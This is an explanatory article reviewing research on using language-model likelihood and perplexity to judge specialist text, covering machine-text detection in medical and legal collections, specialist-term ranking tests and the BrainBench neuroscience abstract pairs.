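The correlations for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L were high but not statistically significant, which can happen only if the researchers compared very few items. With five systems and no ties, for example, Kendall's τ is at least 0.8 in absolute value about 8% of the time by chance alone.

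SummaC, a measure of factual consistency, was very weakly related to the human evaluation. Summaries that two readability formulas rated as easier to read tended to get worse human evaluations. If this holds on a larger sample, perplexity under a general evaluator may have the same problem, because it also tends to favour everyday wording over legal terms.

### Human and machine text in four collections

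Research on detecting machine-written text gives indirect evidence from medicine and law. An old method computes a text's log-likelihood and treats highly probable texts as machine-written. *DivScore* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and others on four collections, each with 1,000 human texts paired with machine-written counterparts.

The reported metric is AUROC, which for this method is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text has a higher log-likelihood than a randomly chosen human one. At 100%, every machine text has a higher log-likelihood than every human text, and 50% is no better than chance.

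| Collection | GPT-4o | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about biomedical papers (PubMedQA) | 98.3% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Answers to legal questions (LawStack) | 90.2% | 86.8% | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC) | 81.3% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 88.2% |
| Australian laws and judgments (OALC) | 32.3% | 47.3% | 93.8% | 70.4% |

Nobody rated the quality of these texts, so the figures can't show which are better. If log-likelihood were used as a quality score, GPT-4o's text would score higher than the human text in 98% of random pairs from PubMedQA but in only 32% of pairs from the Australian legal documents. This gap probably arises because the human texts differ in how predictable they are, since GPT-4o is unlikely to write far better than biomedical researchers and far worse than Australian judges.

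Chen and colleagues argue that detectors fail in specialist fields because human and machine texts both look unfamiliar to a general model. That would explain a figure near 50%, but not one of 32%, which means the human documents are usually more predictable. The paper also mentions that some human texts are highly predictable, which fits the legal documents better. Laws and judgments repeat set phrases and defined terms, and some of these public documents may have been in the evaluator's training data.

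Results for the legal answers are similar to those for the biomedical answers, while results for the formal legal documents differ from both, so the divide isn't between medicine and law. Chen and colleagues also used a general model to measure average entropy per token, a related measure of unpredictability. Human text averaged 1.24 in the hospital notes and 2.07 in PubMedQA. The difference of 0.83 between these two sets of medical text is about three times the difference between human and machine text in the hospital notes, where machine text averaged 0.98.

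A raw likelihood therefore can't show that a system writes better medical answers than legal documents, or better research answers than hospital notes. A cut-off chosen on one kind of document is also unlikely to work on another. Comparisons need to stay within one kind of document, preferably from one source.

Chen and colleagues also set the cut-off so that the detector would wrongly flag at most one human text in 1,000. At that cut-off, log-likelihood caught none of DeepSeek-V3's legal answers, even though its AUROC was 98.7%. At least two of the human answers must therefore have been at least as predictable as the most predictable machine answer.

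#### Rewording the same text

Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4o's texts through a paraphrasing program and separately replaced individual words. Both changes are supposed to preserve the content.

| Collection | Original | Paraphrased | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 98.3% | 88.1% | 69.9% |
| LawStack | 90.2% | 65.6% | 48.5% |
| MIMIC | 81.3% | 14.8% | 24.8% |
| OALC | 32.3% | 11.4% | 8.4% |

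GPT-4o's hospital notes were more probable than the human notes in 81% of pairs before paraphrasing, but in only 15% afterwards. Paraphrasing may have made some notes clumsier or introduced errors, and no experts checked the notes in the study. But if the facts stayed mostly the same, word choice affected the score far more than a changed dose would.

#### Who wrote the evaluator's training text

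Chen and colleagues' method, DivScore, uses a second model trained further on medical and legal text. Training this model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 improved detection, but training it on human-written medical and legal text made detection worse than no extra training.

The likely reason is that training makes a model assign higher probability to text like its training data. After the model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, average entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.41 for machine texts and from 1.60 to 0.92 for human texts. The relative gap grew, which helps a detector. The same training would bias a quality score toward text that resembles a language model's answers. Anyone choosing a domain-adapted evaluator should therefore check who wrote its training text, as well as which field it covers.

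### Perplexity as a measure of expertise

Perplexity on fixed expert text seems a more reasonable measure, since it scores every model on the same words. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) tested whether this perplexity shows how much a model knows about a field.

Researchers trained copies of GPT-2 XL further on six sets of academic text: artificial intelligence, computational linguistics, materials science, culture and humanities, and two mixtures of artificial intelligence with an unrelated field. They measured how well each copy, and the original model, handled text about artificial intelligence. Copies trained on related fields should do better than those trained on unrelated ones.

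The models' perplexity on papers about artificial intelligence followed this expected order less closely than the researchers' own measure did. The same was true for Llama-2-7B, a newer and larger model. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 12 fields in turn, from the least to the most similar to artificial intelligence. Its perplexity had no clear relation to its results on the reference test of its knowledge.

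Perplexity agreed well with the reference test when Sharma and colleagues compared six separate base models on economics, but it was unreliable when they compared the chat versions of the same models. Training a model to hold conversations changes the probabilities it assigns to ordinary prose, so its perplexity on academic papers can rise even if it has lost no knowledge of economics.

### Ranking the specialist term

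Sharma and colleagues' alternative measures only how well a model predicts specialist terms. A program builds the test from a collection of papers, without help from people or a language model:

1. It extracts about 300 key phrases from the abstracts, such as "disease spread".
2. It finds sentences in the full papers that are close in meaning to each phrase.
3. It collects the terms that are frequent in those sentences, leaving out words that are common across the whole field.
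4. It cuts each sentence off just before one of these terms and asks the model to continue.

One sentence about infectious disease stops after "in highly coupled", and the correct next term is "metapopulation". The program sorts the model's whole vocabulary by probability and records the correct term's rank, where rank 1 is the most likely continuation. The final figure is the average rank after discarding the highest and lowest 20%, so a few very bad predictions can't dominate it.

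Using ranks removes the effect of a model's confidence. In the invented example below, two models put the same three terms in the same order, but the second is more confident in its first choice.

| Term | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correct term | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Third choice | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Rank of the correct term | 2 | 2 |
| Negative log-probability of the correct term | 1.39 | 2.30 |

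Perplexity would favour the first model, although both models have the same order of preference. This is useful for comparing base models with chat models, whose confidence often differs.

#### How strong the evidence is

To check the measure, Sharma and colleagues wrote 281 test items by hand from a deep learning textbook. Across six base models, average ranks on the automatic and handmade tests had a correlation of 0.99. Even with only six models, the 95% interval is about 0.91 to 0.999, so the agreement is strong. But they checked it only in deep learning, the field in which they developed the method, and not in medicine or law.

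The evidence against perplexity is weaker than the evidence for ranks. The experiments with GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B used a set of prompts written by Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference test. Across the same six base models, the correlation between this test and the handmade one was 0.91, with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.99. The reference test was also scored by the rank of the correct term, so the researchers' own measure had the advantage of sharing its format, while perplexity was calculated over every word of different documents.

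A fairer comparison would use the probabilities of the same specialist terms in the same sentences. Sharma and colleagues recorded these and report that they followed similar trends to the ranks. The improvement therefore seems to come more from scoring only the specialist terms than from replacing probabilities with ranks.

Chen and colleagues' detection tests included a method that uses the average rank of all tokens in a text. For GPT-4o's texts, its AUROC ranged from 30% on the Australian legal documents to 88% on PubMedQA, varying almost as widely as log-likelihood did.

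Rank-based scores have their own weakness because they depend on how a tokenizer splits terms. The program averages the ranks of a term's pieces, and later pieces are usually easy to predict because the model is given the correct earlier ones. If a model ranks the first piece of a three-piece term 900th and the other two first, the term's average rank is about 301. A model with the whole term in its vocabulary might rank it 900th and get a score three times as bad, even though it is no worse at predicting the term.

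The method also evaluates models rather than texts. It tests whether a model assigns high probability to the terms experts use, which is a sensible check before using that model as an evaluator. It doesn't test whether the model would give a lower score to a passage that uses the right terms to make a false claim.

### When a general model looks better

Danu and colleagues, who adapted models to cardiology, give another reason perplexity could favour a general model over a specialist one. A general model may put nearly all its probability on one familiar term, while a specialist model spreads it over several medically plausible terms. If the text uses the familiar term, the general model gets the better perplexity despite containing less medical knowledge.

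The argument holds for a single passage but not for a large, representative collection. Suppose each of four drugs is correct in a quarter of cases. The specialist model gives each drug a probability of 0.25, while the general model gives one drug 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05.

| | Specialist model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability when the favourite is correct | 1.39 | 0.16 |
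| Negative log-probability when another drug is correct | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| Average over all cases | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| Perplexity of the drug names | 4.0 | 9.9 |

The general model does better on a quarter of the passages but much worse over the whole collection. The risk of a misleading result is therefore greatest when a test set is small or full of common cases, or when someone uses perplexity to grade texts one at a time, as GPTScore and generative perplexity do.

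As a possible remedy, Danu and colleagues suggest replacing the hidden word with each of the model's most likely alternatives and measuring how much the perplexity of the surrounding words changes. They did not test this. Using ranks already addresses part of the problem, because a specialist model is penalized only slightly for placing the correct drug third among several plausible ones.

Danu and colleagues instead scored the medical terms separately, which narrowed the Dutch general model's lead over the model trained on hospital records but did not remove it. Experts had not marked the terms in the test documents, so the researchers used one of their own models to find them. On annotated case reports, that model had an F1 between 0.70 and 0.75 in each language when the start and end of a term had to match exactly, and between 0.85 and 0.89 when any overlap counted. The score therefore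 includes some incomplete medical terms and leaves out other terms entirely.

A general model also did better than the adapted ones at marking medical terms. In English, the adapted model had an F1 of 0.65. XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model with no extra cardiology text, reached 0.71 after training on annotated reports in all seven languages. The comparison isn't equal, because XLM-RoBERTa-large is larger and had far more annotated examples.

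## When likelihood can tell correct from incorrect expert text

Likelihood scores do best on specialist text when they are used to choose between two versions of a passage that differ in a single claim. This comparison shows whether the evaluator model gives a correct claim a higher probability than an incorrect one made in nearly the same words. Sharma and colleagues instead ranked specialist terms, which shows whether the model expects the words that experts use.

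### Real abstracts with altered results

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and changed the results, leaving the background and methods alone. They changed as little as possible but kept each abstract coherent, so reversing one finding could mean editing several words. In one example from the paper's supplement, the two versions differ in six places, with swaps between "low" and "high", "increases" and "decreases", and "ON" and "OFF".

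The researchers scored each version separately, after a short prompt telling the model that it is a neuroscientist and that an abstract follows. They counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The 15 models tested, which had about 7 billion to 180 billion parameters, averaged 81.4% correct. The 171 neuroscientists who took the same test had an average of 10 years' experience and averaged 63.4%. Among the fifth of participants who rated their expertise on a given abstract highest, accuracy rose to 66.2%. The cutoff for this group was only about 50 out of 100, so many were probably not specialists in the exact topic.

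The original abstract might score as more likely only because it is written more smoothly than the edited version. To test how much the models relied on the rest of the abstract, Luo and colleagues scored only the sentences that contained a changed result, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they kept a full abstract but mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. Clumsy wording within a sentence would remain when that sentence is scored alone, so it can't explain most of the models' success. Contradictions between a changed result and an unchanged sentence elsewhere could explain more of it, although the editors had instructions to avoid them and people could have spotted them too.

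### Why the rest of the text cancels

Suppose both versions begin with the same text $u$ and end with the same text $v$. Between them, the original has the words $c$ and the altered version has $c'$. By the chain rule, the log-likelihood of the original is

$$\log p(u, c, v) = \log p(u) + \log p(c \mid u) + \log p(v \mid u, c).$$

The altered version has the same formula with $c'$ in place of $c$. Subtracting one from the other gives

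$$\Delta = \left[\log p(c \mid u) - \log p(c' \mid u)\right] + \left[\log p(v \mid u, c) - \log p(v \mid u, c')\right].$$

The subtraction removes $\log p(u)$, and with it the topic, the style and most of the specialist terms, all of which make a single score hard to interpret. The ending $v$ cancels only partly, because the evaluator predicts its words after a different claim in each version. If there are several changes, the same subtraction still exactly cancels everything before the first one.

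The figures below are invented, for an abstract of 300 tokens.

| Part of the abstract | Original | Altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text before the change | −600 | −600 | 0 |
| Changed words | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Shared text after the change | −146 | −147 | +1 |
| Whole abstract | −750 | −753 | +3 |

The perplexities are 12.18 and 12.30, a difference of 1%. Two abstracts on different subjects could easily differ by far more, whichever was accurate. The abstracts in this pair differ only in the changed claim, so a 1% difference is enough to choose between them. Likewise, the rare drug name in the earlier invented example lowers the likelihood of the 5 mg and 50 mg versions equally, so the small penalty for the wrong dose determines which version scores higher.

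Although $u$ drops out of the sum, it still affects every remaining term, because the evaluator uses it to predict the changed words. This is why removing the background and methods lowered accuracy so much. An evaluator that has learned nothing about a brain region can't use its name to predict whether activity there went up or down, even though the rare name's low probability cancels out.

The text after the first change matters too. In the supplement, Luo and colleagues tracked one model's scores through each pair of abstracts. The original had the better score at the first changed token in 71% of pairs and at the end of the abstract in 83%. Later tokens turned a wrong choice into a right one in 20% of pairs and did the reverse in 8%.

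Differences in how common the changed words are don't cancel. If "increases" is twice as common as "decreases" in the evaluator's training data, the version with "increases" may start with an advantage of up to about 0.7 in log-probability. This should roughly even out over many pairs with changes in both directions, but it can determine which version scores higher in a single pair.

The other is length, if the original word and its replacement split into different numbers of tokens, as "polarized" and "depolarized" may. The sum and the average of the log-probabilities can then favour different versions, so replacements with the same number of tokens as the original are safest.

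### Training GPT-2 on neuroscience

The 15 models are all far larger than GPT-2. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, tested whether GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, could do the same task if it was trained on neuroscience papers. They used 1.3 billion tokens from papers published between 2002 and 2022, about a seventh of the text they estimate OpenAI used for the original GPT-2. They set aside a tenth for validation and trained for five passes through the rest.

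They compared four trained versions on the 200 pairs:

| Version of GPT-2 small | Training text | Tokenizer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | General web pages | GPT-2's | Below expert level |
| Further trained | Web pages, then neuroscience | GPT-2's | 63.5% |
| From scratch | Neuroscience only | GPT-2's | Below expert level |
| From scratch, own tokenizer | Neuroscience only | Built from neuroscience text | 63% |

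Further training on experts' papers, without any expert ratings, brought GPT-2 small up to the experts' 63.4%. This is the simplest form of domain-adapted evaluator. The result is still modest, since the evaluator picks the wrong version of more than one abstract in three. With 200 pairs, each accuracy also has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the evaluator's true accuracy could differ from the experts'.

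Luo, Sun and Love found a benefit from the specialist tokenizer only when training from scratch. Their further-trained model kept GPT-2's tokenizer and did just as well. The two tokenizers have vocabularies of the same size but share only 47.9% of their tokens. GPT-4 classed 25.4% of the specialist tokenizer's tokens as related to neuroscience, compared with 12.0% of GPT-2's. Bolton and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from a biomedical tokenizer. One possible reason for the difference is that whole terms take up fewer tokens, so more of a paper fits into each 1,024-token training passage, which may matter more when there is little training text.

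#### Size and general training

Larger models narrow the gap. The table combines figures from this study and the BrainBench preprint, which also covers some smaller models.

| Who or what chose | Parameters | Extra neuroscience training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | 63.4% |
| GPT-2 small, own tokenizer | 124 million | Neuroscience only | 63% |
| GPT-2 large, own tokenizer | 774 million | Neuroscience only | 72% |
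| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | None | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | None | 82.5% |
| 15 larger models, average | 7 to 180 billion | None | 81.4% |

A GPT-2 large trained entirely on neuroscience does about as well as TinyLlama, a somewhat larger general model, and much worse than Phi-3. If the evaluator must be a GPT-2 model, it is worth adapting to the field, but anyone who can run a model of a few billion parameters will probably gain more by switching to one.

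Adapting a larger model seems to improve accuracy less. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues further trained Mistral-7B on the same neuroscience text with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains added ones, here about 8% as many. Two passes through the text took roughly 130 hours of GPU time. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, or about six pairs out of 200.

They call the improvement significant, but their test compared the perplexity of the correct abstracts before and after training. Training on neuroscience papers should lower the perplexity of neuroscience abstracts even if the model gets no better at choosing the correct version. The accuracy gain may be real, but that test doesn't establish it.

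The chat versions of the models also did about 2 to 4 percentage points worse than the base versions. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that perplexity became unreliable for chat models, so a base model is probably the better choice for matched pairs.

#### Reversed text

An evaluator can have higher overall perplexity without being less accurate at choosing the correct text. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These models had higher perplexity than the normal ones, both on held-out papers and on the correct BrainBench abstracts. Their accuracy on the pairs was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

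The perplexities in that study weren't strictly comparable, because the reversed text had its own tokenizer. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) corrected this by using one tokenizer throughout, reversing the order of its tokens, and adding a start marker so that every model also scored the first token. By the chain rule, a perfect model would give a text the same total probability in either direction. The trained models came close. Their perplexities on 9,413 held-out passages correlated above 0.99, but the forward models' perplexity was consistently a little lower. The forward and backward models again did not differ significantly in how often they chose the real abstract.

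The 2025 study is also a replication. It trained 27 models, covering three sizes, three token orders and three random starting points. The models trained on forward and backward text again matched or beat the human experts, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. But the study comes from some of the same researchers, uses the same 200 pairs, and doesn't show how well the method works on medical notes or contracts. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues expect the approach to work in other fields that depend on knowledge, though perhaps less well in mathematics, where results follow from deduction rather than from patterns in earlier findings.

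### How far to trust one choice

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues sorted the BrainBench pairs by the absolute difference in perplexity and found that all 15 models were right more often when the difference was larger. A user could therefore accept the choices with large differences and send the others to an expert.

The size of a perplexity difference is a less useful guide to correctness when the evaluator is small. Luo, Sun and Love fitted a curve that predicts whether a model's choice is correct from the difference in perplexity. The curve's slope was 0.04 for the neuroscience-trained GPT-2 small, 0.60 for medium and 0.87 for large, so with GPT-2 small a large difference is hardly better evidence than a small one.

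A second model adds limited information because the same pairs tend to be difficult for different models. The rank correlation between two models' perplexity differences averaged 0.75, compared with 0.15 between a model's differences and the experts' accuracy. Each pair had only about five expert judgments, so noise must account for part of the low correlation with experts. If people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgments should help.

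*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) examines this on another 100 pairs, whose abstracts GPT-4 had altered. The researchers chose these pairs because the models' lead over people was smaller on them, so people had more to contribute. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues report that combined judgments beat either people or models alone on BrainBench.

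### Could the models have memorized the abstracts?

An evaluator whose training data included the real abstract could pick it without being able to predict anything. The training data for Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon ends in 2022, before the journal published the abstracts, but the cut-off for Mistral is unknown. Neuroscientists also often post preprints months before publication, so the data could have included earlier versions of some abstracts.

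Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked in several ways whether models had memorized the BrainBench abstracts. One was to compare each text's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a text compresses poorly but has very low perplexity, the model has probably memorized it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

The check is weaker than it looks because, in models whose training data the researchers knew, it gave much the same results for articles inside that data as for articles outside it. The researchers suggest that models learn general patterns from papers they see once, without memorizing them. But the similar results could equally mean that the check fails to detect what a model learns from seeing a paper once.

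If the models had memorized abstracts, those from early 2023 should have been easier than later ones, because they are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data. But in the three largest models, the correlation between publication date and difficulty was between −0.03 and 0.03.

The neuroscience-trained GPT-2 models give the cleanest evidence because the researchers controlled all of their training text and left out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts. This rules out memorization as an explanation for their accuracies of 63% to 72%, but not for the larger models' 81%. Phi-3's 82.5% needs the most caution because Microsoft released the model in April 2024, after the abstracts had appeared. The training data of most evaluators since then probably includes the original abstracts too, so anyone testing a current model should build new pairs from papers published after its training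 cut-off.

### False assumptions in explanations

A smaller test used single sentences instead of whole abstracts. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) studied explanations that language models write for simpler models' predictions, such as whether a student will pass a course. The language model receives a table showing how much each fact about the student raised or lowered the prediction, and turns it into a story. The story often contains assumptions that nobody can check against the table, such as that going out a lot harms grades.

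The researchers picked 50 such assumptions at random, set aside three that were actually statements about the data, and rewrote the other 47 by hand to make them unreasonable. They then scored both versions with Llama-3-8B. The unreasonable version had lower perplexity in only five of the 47 pairs, and by small amounts. Choosing the version with lower perplexity would have identified the reasonable assumption about 89% of the time, with a 95% interval from roughly 77% to 95%.

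The largest fall was for a debatable sentence about the effect of an active social life on grades. The largest rise was for one about absences and regular attendance, where the altered version nearly contradicts itself. Most of the statements concern common knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about specialist facts.

Perplexity also works well on short sentences, because they contain little other text to dilute the effect of an error. "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy" under Llama-3-8B. Extracting the claims from a long answer and scoring them one at a time therefore helps.

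#### When a language model writes the false version

The results were much less clear when language models wrote the false assumptions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the table, so that facts that had raised the prediction appeared to lower it, and asked four models to explain it. The perplexity of the models' assumptions should have risen, because they had to justify implausible effects, such as a team's goals reducing its chance of an award.

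For Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large, it fell by 4 to 18 points from averages of about 74 to 93. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 14-point rise. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues think the models wrote whatever would sound plausible instead of simply negating the true assumption. The models also described between 15% and 31% of the effects in the reversed table in their original direction.

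These sentences were no longer matched pairs. Each model could use new wording and a new argument, so perplexity again reflected how natural the sentence sounded. The researchers recommend treating high perplexity as a reason to look more closely, and not relying on it alone. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct, since a fluent model can give a false claim a plausible justification.

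### Answers without a matching version

Most texts people want to evaluate don't come in matched pairs. Two chatbots asked the same medical question will choose different facts, put them in a different order and write different amounts. Their answers share no long passage whose likelihood would cancel out, so comparing their likelihoods has all the problems of scoring each answer on its own.

A user can create a pair by altering one claim in an answer, then score both versions. A person or program has to choose which claims to alter and how, and a discharge letter with 30 facts needs at least 30 pairs. The better-scoring version can still be wrong, as when the correct dose is 20 mg and the two versions list 5 mg and 50 mg.

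The method is most practical when the alternatives are few and known in advance, such as whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure, or whether a finding is on the left or the right. Even then, the evaluator needs information that helps predict the answer. For example, it can't determine which of a patient's knees is injured from general medical knowledge alone, so the prompt needs to include the patient's notes.

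#### True but surprising findings

The evaluator has no access to the experiment, so it prefers the result that the background, the methods and its training text make more likely. Suppose 90 out of 100 similar experiments find an increase and 10 find a decrease. An evaluator that always prefers "increase" gets 90% of the pairs right but fails on every unexpected result. Readers may need the most help with those 10, because an unexpected result could be a discovery or a mistake.

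Luo, Rechardt and colleagues also warn that scientists might abandon a study because a model predicts a different outcome than they do. They note that the disagreement may reveal a gap or error in the literature, in which case the study could lead to a breakthrough. A result that a model confidently predicts might be only a small advance.

In medicine, an evaluator with the same weakness could give a low score to a correct note about an unusual patient. A doctor may prescribe an uncommon dose because of kidney disease, and an evaluator that hasn't learned that connection will score the usual dose higher.

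#### Errors that the evaluator learns from its field

BrainBench counts the published result as correct, although some published results don't replicate. An evaluator trained on a field's papers learns the field's mistakes along with its knowledge. If most papers from 2002 to 2022 repeated a false claim, the evaluator would give that claim a higher probability than its correction. Journals also tend to prefer positive results to null ones, so an evaluator trained on them may assign positive results too high a probability.

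BrainBench can't reveal these faults, because its correct answers come from the same literature. The *Journal of Neuroscience*, which supplied every abstract in the test, is also one of the 100 journals in the training text. A user who adapts an evaluator should therefore also test it on pairs whose correct answer is supported by stronger evidence than a single paper, such as a large replication or later work that overturned the original claim.
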